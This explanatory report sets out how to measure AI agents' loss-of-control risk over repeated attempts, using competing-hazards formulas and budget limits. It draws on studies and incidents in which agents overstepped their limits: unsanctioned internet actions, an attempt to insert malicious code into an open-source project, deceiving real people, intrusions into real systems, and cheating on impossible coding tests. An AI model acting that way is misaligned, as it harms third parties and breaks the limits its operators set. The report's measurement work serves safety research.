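# Measuring an AI agent's loss-of-control risk over repeated attempts

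## What counts as an attempt and what counts as losing control

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses tools to run commands, write files and send messages, then acts again based on the results. Loss of control means that an agent acts outside the limits its operators set or, in the most serious sense, that nobody can bring it back within them. Agents try again when they fail, sometimes hundreds of times within one task, and developers run the same model on thousands or millions of tasks, so a loss of control too rare to show up in one trial may become likely over many. Estimating this risk from trial records requires defining what one trial is and what counts as losing control, and published figures differ on both.

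A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, shows how much depends on these decisions. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but the human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

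In AISI's report, at least one unsanctioned action occurred in 8.2% of runs (10 of 122), and the average run contained 0.16 unsanctioned actions (19 actions across 122 runs). The chance that an agent oversteps on any single try can't be calculated from the report, because it doesn't count the tries within each run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Share of runs | Actions per run |
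|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 0.16 |

The count of nine runs for Mythos 5 is the total minus the one run in which AISI places both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions. No model in the table has the overall rate of 8.2%, which would change with a different mix of models. The 19 actions do not amount to 19 separate failures, because Mythos 5's 17 actions were clustered. Scattered at random over its 43 runs, they would have occurred in about 14 of them, but they occurred in nine, and AISI traces most of the behaviour to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

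The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look unsolvable within its rules. AISI declines to say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

### Attempts, runs and exposure

The word "attempt" is ambiguous. In AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report* on his weblog, "122 evaluation attempts" means 122 full runs of the challenge. A reader who took an attempt to be a single try within a run would read 8.2% as the chance of overstepping per try, which could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

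In this report, a run is one complete execution of an agent on one task, and it contains one or more attempts. An attempt is one try by the agent, counted in a unit fixed beforehand. The unit can be a tool call (one command to an outside program), a turn (one exchange between model and environment) or a submitted answer. The attempt budget, K, is the largest number of attempts a run may use. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred, measured in attempts, runs or hours, and is the denominator of any failure rate.

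Suppose a coding agent may submit up to 20 answers in a run. Its first six fail the tests and the seventh passes, so the run has seven attempts. Along the way the agent made 90 tool calls, one of which altered a file outside the folder it had permission to change. The violation rate is then one per run, one per seven submitted answers, or one per 90 tool calls, although the agent's conduct is the same in each case. The unit has to be chosen before counting starts, because someone who chooses it afterwards can choose whichever one gives the rate they want.

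Doing the same calculation with AISI's numbers requires guessing how many tool calls each run made. If the runs averaged 100 tool calls, the 19 actions would be 0.16% of calls; at an average of 1,000, they would be 0.016%. Neither figure would be a proper rate, because one catalogued "action" may have taken many tool calls, so the numerator and denominator would be in different units.

AISI's report is typical in this. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), a single-author preprint, audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and 22 incident reports. The evaluations used 17 different attempt units, from the tool call to the minute of clock time, and 53 of the evaluations either counted only whole runs, episodes or tasks, or stated no budget in their own unit. The incident reports gave neither the number of out-of-scope tries before the one that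 took effect nor the number that a barrier had blocked, because people write these reports after something has happened and describe the try that worked. One person did the first round of coding, with a blind second pass over all the incidents and a sample of the evaluations, so the exact counts may shift a little.

An agent can make repeated attempts within one run or across separate runs, and a single total of attempts doesn't distinguish the two. An agent that retries within a run faces the same task with a record of what has already failed, and it uses up the obvious routes first. Separate runs of the same model normally start afresh, often on different tasks and at the same time. A hundred attempts in one run therefore don't carry the same risk as a hundred runs of one attempt each. AISI describes an agent that kept searching for a way through a difficult task until some of the routes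 it found involved deceiving real people; a run cut off after its first attempt would probably not have got that far. An operator can cap retries within a run, but the number of runs depends largely on how many people use the model. Separate runs are also not always independent, since some of AISI's agents picked up accounts and materials that agents in other runs had left in public view.

### Degrees of losing control

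"Loss of control" varies more in meaning than "attempt". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two official definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 also required that there be no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that deletes a company's database against instructions arguably meets the European definition but falls far short of the other two.

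Stix and colleagues grade loss of control on a three-level scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate their cost. They rated these 12 on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, is easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from a 2011 US national risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. The other four are strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

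Stix and colleagues used the same monetary estimate as a proxy for both of the scale's axes, so the plot cannot separate a large harm that soon stops from a small one that nobody can stop. An agent that had escaped every means of shutting it down but had so far done little damage would be plotted among the deviations.

The terms also conflict. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, because none of the concrete scenarios they found falls below their threshold. They class the failures seen so far as deviations, including a deleted production database and a purchase that an agent made without asking its user. AISI's 19 actions, which caused no known harm, belong in the same class. Yet deviations are the only degree anyone has counted, and Stix and colleagues allow that some may be "canaries in the coal mine" for more serious kinds.

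### A countable event

Counting losses of control requires a yes-or-no test. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide one in *The Missing Boundary*, a study of 1,800 runs in simulated workplaces. They define a run as showing loss of control if, at some step, the agent takes an action its operator did not authorise for that situation, the action observably changes the outside environment, and no safeguard interrupts the change. By this definition, an agent has not lost control if it only considers an unauthorised action, says it will take one, or tries one and is stopped by a safeguard. A fixed rule assigns the label from the state of the environment, so the label does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

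The definition used here separates out-of-scope attempts from out-of-scope effects, which reports often merge. An out-of-scope attempt is an action aimed at something the operator did not authorise, whether or not it succeeds. An out-of-scope effect is such an attempt that changed something outside the authorised limits. From here on, each out-of-scope effect counts as a loss-of-control event, though it may be mild on the scale of Stix and colleagues. Bouke cites an evaluation in which one model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and carried it out in three, which gives a rate of 92% by attempts and 12% by effects. A good record includes both rates, because a laboratory that recorded only effects could tighten its barriers, see the rate fall and wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

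AISI's cases show that an unsuccessful attempt can still have effects. The malicious code never entered the project, but the agent made changes outside the authorised limits by opening accounts and posting a proposal on a real public site. AISI and the site's operator later had to remove what it left. OpenAI (2026) also reports, in its own account of the test, that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside service providers while looking for a way into the simulated network. The count of 19 therefore includes both attempts that had no effect and attempts that changed something, and AISI's summary does not separate them.

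The total also depends on which actions the operator allowed. OpenAI says the task prompt listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but included no guidance on how the agents could use the open internet. AISI classed GPT-5.6 Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network and the task did not require them. That interpretation seems reasonable, but an evaluator with a written rule on internet use might have reached a total other than 19.

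Counting attempts by their effects avoids having to settle what the agent thought it was doing. AISI could not establish how far its agents treated the people they contacted as part of a fictional exercise. But an effect-based count records a mistake and a knowing breach as the same event. Official practice may also limit the count to significant actions. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, reports that three US agencies issued voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 defining a "control incident" as significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. Two organisations with different thresholds for "significant" would report different numbers from identical logs.

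### From small events to the irreversible one

The chance of irreversible loss of control depends on more than the rate of out-of-scope effects. If every irreversible loss begins with a countable out-of-scope effect, the chance of such a loss equals the chance of an out-of-scope effect multiplied by the chance that the effect then grows into something nobody can reverse. AISI's runs help estimate the first factor under AISI's conditions. Their only evidence on the second is that no effect grew in this way in the ten affected runs.

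Unauthorised actions can inform estimates of loss-of-control risk only if losing control involves such actions, and it may not. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions until their control is nominal. The passive kind can happen without any unauthorised action.

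Someone would also have to know the second factor. Bengio and colleagues write that a severe case requires capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. A small event is evidence of the propensity and of an environment that allowed the agent to act on it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent could resist people trying to stop it. AISI's staff ended all the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity, and nothing in the report suggests that any agent resisted.

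The second factor, the chance that any one out-of-scope effect becomes irreversible, would also have to stay constant. If out-of-scope effects fell from 100 to 50 per million runs between one model and the next, but that chance rose from one in ten million to one in a million, the danger would grow fivefold even though the count had halved. These numbers are invented because nobody has real ones. The small events would also have to be detected. The unsanctioned behaviour in AISI's test began on 25 July and went unnoticed until a general security alert revealed it on the 28th.

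There is little direct evidence on the severe outcome. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. It rates loss of control "weakly plausible" and stresses that the phrase grades the evidence and is not a probability. None of the studies scored high on external validity, meaning whether findings carry over to real deployment, and the models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. AISI's runs, a year later, are somewhat closer to real deployment because real people were on the receiving end, but the filters were off, so they do not represent ordinary use either. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible experiments may never reach high external validity for the most dangerous properties. If they are right, the second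 factor will remain a matter of judgement for a long time.

### The elementary formula

For the countable event the arithmetic of repetition is simple, at least to begin with. Let p be the chance of the event in one trial and n the number of trials. One trial passes without the event with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

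1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of an event on each trial is p = 0.001, the chance of at least one event is 1.0% over 10 trials, 9.5% over 100 trials, and 63% over 1,000 trials. The average number of events in 1,000 trials is one, but the chance of seeing any is below 100% because some batches of 1,000 contain more than one event and others contain none. AISI's two rates differ for a related reason, since 0.16 is an average number of actions and 8.2% is the share of runs with at least one.

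A trial in the formula can be an attempt or a whole run, as long as p refers to the same unit. The formula also relies on three assumptions, each tested in a later section.

The calculation assumes that the probability of an unsanctioned action, p, is constant, but AISI's table shows that it varies by model. For ten further runs under the same conditions, the overall rate of 8.2% gives a 57% chance of at least one run with an unsanctioned action, while Mythos 5's own rate gives 90% and GPT-5.6 Sol's gives 25%. The probability may also change within a run as failures accumulate.

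It assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that one event doesn't change how likely the next one is. This assumption fails when agents reuse what other agents left behind.

The formula also assumes that all n attempts happen. Real runs end early because the agent finishes the task, gives up or hands the task to a person. If an agent has a budget of 1,000 attempts but always finishes by its fifth, its risk per run is at most 0.5% at p = 0.001, whereas applying the formula to the full budget gives 63%.

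## How one run ends: completion, stopping or overstepping

Many runs end before they use up their attempt budget, so the chance of an out-of-scope effect in a run depends on both how readily the agent oversteps and how quickly the run ends in other ways. Medical statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. A patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer, so a forecast of cancer deaths that leaves out heart attacks is too high.

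Bouke applies the same method to agents and acknowledges that the mathematics is standard. The new parts are the choice of endings and the use of the attempt budget to measure exposure.

### What can happen at each attempt

In Bouke's model, a run can end in four ways at any attempt, and otherwise it continues. The chances below are invented and describe one example agent.

| What happens at the attempt | Symbol | Chance | Does the run end? |
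|---|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the task within its limits | s | 0.05 | Yes |
| The agent stops safely | g | 0.04 | Yes |
| The agent causes an out-of-scope effect | e | 0.01 | Yes |
| A monitor terminates the run | d | 0 | Yes |
| None of these | 1 − h | 0.90 | No |

Each of s, g, e and d is a hazard, the chance that an event happens at a given attempt if the run has not already ended. Their sum, h, is the total hazard, the chance that the run ends in any way at that attempt. For the example agent, h is 0.10.

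In a safe stop, the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a human, using a route the operator has allowed, and then takes no further action. Bouke discusses a test from Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models in which an agent reported a matter to regulators and the media. Bouke classes this as an out-of-scope effect because nobody had authorised it.

When an out-of-scope attempt is blocked, the run continues and the agent goes on to its next attempt. This is common where barriers are strict. Bouke cites a 2026 test of coding agents by Davidovich and colleagues, who recorded a blocked action in 33% of 2,051 trials under a strict permission policy. Some of those runs continued until they timed out or produced a wrong solution.

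A monitor contributes to d only if it can end the run, because logging alone doesn't change the run's outcome.

The model counts only the first out-of-scope effect in each run and treats the run as over at that point, even if the real agent carries on. The 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found in ten runs would therefore count as at most ten events. A larger model would be needed to cover what an agent does after its first effect, whether it stops, repairs the damage or makes it worse.

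### Adding up the chances over a run

At its first attempt the example agent has a 1% chance of overstepping. To overstep at the second attempt, the run must first get through the first without ending, which has a 90% chance, so the chance is 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%. For the third attempt it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1% = 0.81%. A run can have its first effect at only one attempt, so these chances can simply be added. The total up to attempt K is the cumulative incidence of overstepping, F(K). With subscripts for the attempt number:

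F(K) = e₁ + (1 − h₁)e₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)e₃ + … (K terms in all)

If the hazards stay the same from one attempt to the next, the terms form a geometric series, and the sum simplifies to:

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The term in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended in some way by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are oversteps. The longer formula holds whether or not real hazards stay constant as failures accumulate.

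The probability that the example agent oversteps within ten attempts is F(10) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5%. The agent completes the task in 32.6% of runs and stops safely in 26.1%, and 34.9% of runs are still going when the budget runs out. The elementary formula, which assumes that every run makes all ten attempts, gives 9.6%.

F(K) also equals e multiplied by the average number of attempts a run makes. With a budget of ten, the example agent makes 6.5 attempts on average, each with a 1% chance of overstepping. Anything that lengthens runs raises the risk, even if the chance of overstepping at each attempt stays the same.

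If the number of attempts is unlimited, every run eventually ends, so the bracket goes to 1 and F(K) approaches e/h. For the example agent, e is 1% and runs last ten attempts on average, so this limit is 10%. The elementary formula approaches 100% instead.

On an impossible task, the agent can't complete the task without overstepping, so s = 0. The total hazard falls to 0.05, the average length of an unlimited run doubles to 20 attempts, and the long-run probability of overstepping rises to 20%. That probability reaches 100% only if the agent also never stops and no monitor intervenes.

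The limit alone is a poor guide to the risk in a short run. Bouke compares two agents that never stop safely. At each attempt, one has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of overstepping, while the other has a 10% chance of each. Both have a limit of 50%, but within ten attempts the first agent oversteps in 9.1% of runs and the second in 44.6%. Reporting only the ratio of completions to oversteps would hide this difference.

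### The largest budget that keeps risk within a tolerance

An operator can turn the formula round and ask how many attempts to allow. Let ε be the highest chance of an out-of-scope effect per run that the operator will accept. If ε is at or above e/h, no budget can exceed it. Otherwise the largest admissible budget is:

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

With a tolerance of 5%, the example agent may have six attempts, because the risk is 4.7% at six and 5.2% at seven. The table shows how this limit changes when one or two hazards change and the others stay the same.

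| Case | Risk by attempt 10 | Limit | Largest budget at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example agent | 6.5% | 10% | 6 |
| Impossible task (s = 0) | 8.0% | 20% | 5 |
| Impossible task, agent never stops (s = g = 0) | 9.6% | 100% | 5 |
| Safe stopping doubled (g = 0.08) | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7 |
| Monitor added (d = 0.05) | 5.4% | 6.7% | 8 |
| Overstepping halved (e = 0.005) | 3.3% | 5.3% | 30 |

Safe stopping makes little difference to the risk in short runs but greatly reduces it in long ones. On an impossible task, an agent that never stops can be allowed five attempts, the same number as one that stops at the example rate, because few runs of either kind would end within five attempts. Over 100 attempts, the risk is 63% for the agent that never stops and 20% for the one that does. An operator who tests agents over only a few attempts could easily conclude that the ability to stop hardly matters.

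The bound is also very sensitive to e when the limit lies close to the tolerance. The agent may have 30 attempts if e is 0.005, but if e is 0.0047, the limit falls just below 5% and the formula allows any number. No realistic test could tell those two values apart, so an operator should not take "any number" literally. Bouke describes the result as conditional on the model, not as a guarantee. However the hazards change between attempts, though, a larger budget can never lower F(K).

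Incident data give some reason to worry about impossible tasks. OpenAI reported on a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. This ratio is per task and does not account for the number of attempts. Unsolved tasks also produce longer runs, which give agents more time to post, so run length alone may explain some of the difference. Some of the never-solved tasks may also be possible.

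### Trying and succeeding: e = ab

For an out-of-scope effect to happen, the agent has to try and the environment has to let the attempt work. Bouke splits the hazard accordingly:

e = a × b

Here a, the attempt disposition, is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt at a given point in a run. The boundary yield, b, is the chance that such an attempt takes effect. The product is exact because a and b are defined for the same attempts, in the same situation and with the same history.

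Very different agents can have the same e. The three below all have e = 0.01 and match the example agent's chances of completing and stopping, so they have the same 6.5% risk over ten attempts.

| a | b | Blocked attempts per 100 runs | Risk by attempt 10 | Risk by attempt 10 if the barrier fails (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 59 | 6.5% | 46.2% |

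Only the count of blocked attempts distinguishes these agents. It shows that the agent in the bottom row stays at 6.5% only because the barrier is good.

The last column assumes that an agent would try just as often with the barrier gone. The equation e = ab doesn't support that causal claim. Bouke warns against reading a as a property of the agent and b as a property of the environment. What the agent tries depends on which tools it sees, what feedback it gets and what has already failed. Whether an attempt works depends partly on which one the agent chose, so a more skilled agent could raise b without any change to the barrier. Halving either a or b halves e if the other stays fixed, but a tighter barrier might also lower a by discouraging the agent, or might send the agent looking for other routes.

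Even so, each control mainly affects one quantity. Training and instructions affect a and g, which are largely the developer's responsibility. Isolation, permissions and careful handling of passwords affect b, which is largely the operator's responsibility. A cap on retries lowers K, and a monitor that can end the run raises d.

### Experiments that recorded both attempts and effects

Few experiments have measured both a and b, and the best-known figures do not measure both. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two language models access to a simulated bank with a limit on transfer size. In one condition the bank blocked prohibited transfers, and in another it recorded them and let them through. For Llama 3.1, on tasks that required some arithmetic first, they report an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%.

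Yu and colleagues took the 82% from the condition that blocked every prohibited transfer and the 41% from the condition that blocked none. Bouke treats the two percentages as measurements from the same runs, which would put b at one half. But the design fixed b at 0 in one condition and 1 in the other, so dividing 41 by 82 does not estimate it. If the agent behaved the same way in both conditions, the two rates should have been equal.

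The apparent gap between the two conditions may come from the choice of denominator. Yu and colleagues ran 50 scenarios per condition but give a sample of 100 for this result. If the agent broke the rule in 41 of 50 runs in each condition, dividing the combined count by 100 would give 82%, while dividing either condition's count by 100 would give 41%. The true rate would then be 82% in both conditions. The published figures don't show whether this is what happened. They do show that Llama 3.1 often attempted prohibited transfers, although it gave no rule-breaking advice when it had no tools.

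*LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (Ivanov, 2025) reports a test in which seven models took a quiz that nobody could pass honestly. The models were told that cheating was forbidden and that a monitor was watching. OpenAI's o4-mini tried to cheat in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three of those 23, or 13%.

That share is still not b, because b refers to single attempts and a run may contain several. If each of the 23 runs had held two attempts, a yield of about 7% per attempt would have produced the same result. Other endings also affected the count, since the monitor failed the quiz automatically after two violations and some agents that had begun to cheat gave up voluntarily. Ivanov counted a run as successful only if the agent got every question marked correct, so agents in some of the other 20 runs may also have changed something they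 shouldn't have.

OpenAI's o3 faced the same barrier, attempted to cheat in four runs and succeeded in two. The difference between 2 in 4 and 3 in 23 is consistent with the success rate depending on the agent as well as the barrier, but with numbers this small it could easily be chance.

Holding b fixed is a cleaner way to study a. In some of the simulated workplaces that Ying and colleagues built, the unsafe tools kept working whatever the agent's instructions were, so any attempt took effect and b was 1. The agent lost control in 62% of runs across ten high-risk settings when the limits on its authority were degraded, and in 0% when the original limits were restored. Bouke notes that only a can have changed. The percentages are shares of whole runs, so they don't show at which attempt the agent was likely to overstep.

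### Giving the agent a way to stop

Of the ways a run can end, stopping is the easiest for developers to add, and one experiment suggests that adding it can sharply reduce overstepping. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written description. The agents were told to follow the description, so any run that passed the tests had broken the rules. In the main set-up, agents kept working for a fixed number of turns. In a variant, they could flag the task for a human, which ended the run at once. On one set of tasks, the share of runs in which the agent cheated fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3 when this option was available. The share for Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

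A rise in g would produce such a fall, but so would a drop in a, since an agent with an honest way out may be under less pressure to cheat. Zhong and colleagues report cheating rates but not the share of runs that ended in a flag, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Agents could submit up to ten answers. If each submission is one attempt with constant hazards, a cheating hazard of about 7.5% gives a 54% chance of cheating over ten submissions. For flagging alone to lower that total to 9%, GPT-5 would have had to flag the task at about three in four submissions. This is possible, but a lower cheating hazard would give the same total with fewer flags. The measured outcome is breaking a coding instruction, which is milder than most out-of-scope effects.

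The same experiment shows that a and b are hard to separate. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell almost to zero. Bouke interprets this as b falling towards zero because the shortcut stopped working. But an agent that can't see the tests also has little to aim at, so a probably fell too.

Instructions to stop can reduce cheating even without a special exit. On a simpler set of coding tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of runs under a loose prompt and in 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. o3 still cheated in 33% of runs under the strict prompt. The strict prompt also told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, so it may have changed both a and g.

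### How often agents stop

Agents often carry on with tasks they can't complete. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) made 1,036 tasks infeasible by removing a tool that every successful run had used, then measured how often each of nine models continued when it should have stopped. The rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. These are unweighted averages over four task collections of different sizes. Pooling all 1,036 tasks gives rates of about 22% and 65%.

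In the model's terms, the rate is the share of runs that never reached a safe stop. It doesn't give a value of g per attempt, because the prompt told each agent to judge whether the task was feasible before doing anything, so most of the stopping reflects that one early decision. A design that made this decision more explicit, with one model planning and another carrying out the plan, did better. The best pair of models continued on only 2.6% of the tasks.

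The assumption that s = 0 does not hold exactly. Human checkers confirmed about 95% of a sample of the tasks as infeasible, so a few had a legitimate solution. Cheng and colleagues also found that models sometimes gave the correct answer without the missing tool, perhaps because they had memorised it from public data. The experiment has no forbidden action, so a high rate of continuing shows only exposure to the risk of overstepping.

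A stop rate is also hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports how many runs ran out of budget. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported this in *HopRefusalBench*, which gave ten models 889 questions with no proper answer and allowed up to eight searches for each. The best model stopped for the right reason in 42.9% of runs. The other runs can end in very different ways, as three of the ten models show.

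| Model | Stopped for the right reason | Answered anyway | Used up all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |

The small remainder in each row stopped for a wrong or vague reason. Qwen3.6-27B gave wrong answers in far fewer runs than GPT-5.4, which makes it look much safer, but more than half of its runs had not ended when the searches ran out. Statisticians call such runs censored because observation stopped before they ended. With more searches, Qwen3.6-27B could have answered anyway in between 26.1% and 80.9% of its runs. For GPT-5.4, the range is only a tenth of a percentage point wide.

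Xie and colleagues also report that search "overturned" between 20.4% and 67.3% of correct refusals, depending on the model. These figures compare two separate runs of each question, one with search and one without. Bouke interprets them as runs in which further exposure reversed a stop, but no single run included such a reversal, so the figures don't show that safe stops are unstable within a run.

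### Stops that come too late or don't work

Stopping protects only if it happens before the harmful action takes effect. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may discover the reason to stop only by using its tools, and that critical actions are often irreversible, so recognising the problem afterwards may not help. The competing-hazards model reflects this by classifying each run by its first terminal event.

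By that rule, one of Bouke's examples of stopping belongs under overstepping. During tests by the evaluator Irregular, Google's Gemini intruded into real systems three times, and Bouke reports that it stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. Bouke counts these stops as evidence of a positive g, but also lists the case as having an out-of-scope effect. If the intrusion came first, the run had already ended in overstepping before Gemini stopped. Bouke classes a similar case as overstepping, in which an Anthropic research model stopped its attack after realising that the computer it had broken into was unrelated to its task.

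Gemini's three stops are still encouraging because they suggest that the agent would stop once it understood the situation. They are relevant to how far an effect spreads, which matters for the more serious degrees of losing control. They don't help estimate g, which would also require the runs in which Gemini faced a boundary it had not yet crossed.

An agent may also try to stop and fail. Bouke describes an Anthropic test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used a command to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The agent tried to give up seven more times. Bouke defines q as the chance that the agent tries to stop at a given attempt. If every such try succeeds, q equals g. In this test, q was clearly above zero and g was zero.

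For the example agent, a broken stop command would reduce g from 0.04 to 0. The risk over ten attempts would rise from 6.5% to 7.7%, and the limit from 10% to 16.7%. On an impossible task, the limit would rise from 20% to 100%, even though the agent's dispositions had not changed. If a log recorded only how runs ended, the agent would appear never to have tried to stop, and a developer might retrain it instead of fixing the command.

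### Estimating the hazards from logs

Suppose an operator has logs of ten runs (the data are invented). In advance, the operator gave four of the runs a budget of three attempts each and the other six a budget of six attempts each.

| Run | Budget | Last attempt | How the run ended | Blocked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Completed | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Out-of-scope effect | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Budget ran out | 0 |
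| 4 | 3 | 3 | Budget ran out | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | Safe stop | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | Completed | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | Out-of-scope effect | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | Completed | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | Safe stop | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | Budget ran out | 1 |

The operator wants to know the chance of an out-of-scope effect within six attempts. The share of runs that had one, two in ten or 20%, is probably too low an estimate because runs 3 and 4 ended before attempts four to six, when the agent might have overstepped. Leaving out the three runs that hit their budgets gives two in seven, or 29%, which is too high because it excludes attempts in which nothing went wrong.

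The Aalen–Johansen estimator uses each run up to the point where its log ends. For each attempt, it multiplies the share of runs still going that overstepped at that attempt by the estimated chance that a run gets that far. The sum of these products up to attempt K estimates F(K). This is the long formula for F(K) with observed shares in place of the hazards.

| Attempt | Runs still going | Effects | Other endings | Chance of getting this far | Added to F |
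|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 × 1/8 = 0.10 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 × 1/4 = 0.15 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Between attempts three and four, the number of runs still going drops from six to four because two runs used up their budgets. The chance of getting that far stays at 0.60, since running out of budget is not one of the endings. The estimated chance of overstepping within six attempts is F(6) = 25%. The same method gives 35% for completion, 25% for a safe stop and 15% for still going after six attempts. If all ten runs had had the same budget, the estimate at that budget would have been the share of runs that overstepped.

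Runs that have completed or safely stopped can't overstep later. Treating them as censored too is a common mistake, which on these data gives a risk of 1 − (7/8 × 3/4), or 34%. That would be the risk for an agent that could never finish or stop, if its chance of overstepping at each attempt stayed the same.

Counting blocked attempts lets the operator estimate a and b separately. The ten runs contain 31 attempts, of which six were out of scope. Four of those six were blocked and two were effective. Pooled over all attempts, a is 6/31, or about 0.19, b is 2/6, or about 0.33, and e is 2/31, or about 0.06. Without the last column of the log, the operator could estimate only e. These estimates are all very rough because the data include only two effective out-of-scope attempts.

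The 25% estimate also assumes that the budgets were unrelated to how the runs were going. If someone had cut runs 3 and 4 short because the agent was starting to behave suspiciously, those runs would have been more likely than the others to overstep, and the estimate would be too low. Such an intervention should be recorded as a termination, with its own hazard d.

An agent that knows its budget may behave differently with one attempt left than with four. Estimates from runs with a single budget remain valid for that budget but may not apply to another. Pooling the two budgets in the example is sound only if the agents with three attempts would have gone on to behave like those with six, which is more plausible if nobody told them the limit.

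The log must also record every out-of-scope attempt. If agents hide some attempts or the monitoring misses them, the estimates of a and e will be too low, no matter how many runs the operator collects. Bouke's audit found no published evaluation that released everything this method needs.

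## Whether the chance of overstepping changes during a run

The short formula for F(K) and the largest admissible budget that follows from it assume that the hazard of overstepping is the same at every attempt. The hazard may rise if an agent uses up the permitted routes and turns to forbidden ones, or fall if the agent settles into a safe approach. Short tests understate the risk of long runs if the hazard rises and overstate it if the hazard falls.

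The rate of overstepping in the logs can fall over successive attempts even if the chance stays constant within each run. Suppose about 10% of runs overstep at the first attempt, but only 3% of the runs still going overstep at the eleventh. The agents may have become more careful, or each run's chance of overstepping may have stayed constant while the riskiest runs ended early and dropped out of the count.

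### The selection effect in pooled runs

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 runs can end only by overstepping. Half are on risky tasks, with a constant hazard of 20% per attempt, and half are on safer tasks, with a constant hazard of 1% per attempt.

| Attempt | Risky runs still going | Safer runs still going | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 10.5% |
| 6 | 164 | 475 | 5.9% |
| 11 | 54 | 452 | 3.0% |
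| 21 | 6 | 409 | 1.3% |

The pooled hazard falls by more than two thirds over ten attempts, although the risk within each run stays the same. Statisticians call these differences in underlying risk between runs heterogeneity, and the fall they produce is a selection effect.

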